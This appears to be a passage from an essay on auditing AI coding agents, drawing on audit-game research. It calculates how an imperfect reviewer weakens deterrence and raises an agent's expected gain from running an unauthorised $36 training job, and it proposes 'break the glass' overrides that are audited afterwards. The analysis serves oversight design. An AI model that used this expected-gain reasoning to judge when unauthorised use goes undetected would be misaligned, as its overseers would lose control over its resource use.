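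The assumption that an audit always detects misuse is weak when the reviewer has to judge a job's purpose. Suppose the reviewer recognises an unrelated training job only 60 per cent of the time. A 75 per cent chance of an audit then deters only as much as a 45 per cent chance of a perfect audit, and the expected gain from running the $36 job without authorisation rises from $9 to $19.80. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which calculates audit policies for a related problem, leaves noisy or partial verification as an open question.

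Choosing the right reviewer can reduce these errors. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each inspect only certain targets, such as managers who check only their own staff. In the coding agent's case, the finance department could check the $36, but only someone who knows how to train models could judge whether halving the learning rate was a sensible experiment.

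Human audits can also replace some approvals. Blocki and colleagues mention "break the glass", in which hospital staff may override an access rule in an emergency but face an audit for doing so. An agent that needs another dataset at 2 a.m. could have a similar right, with a spending limit of perhaps $20. It would state its reason and continue, and the engineer would read the trace in the morning.
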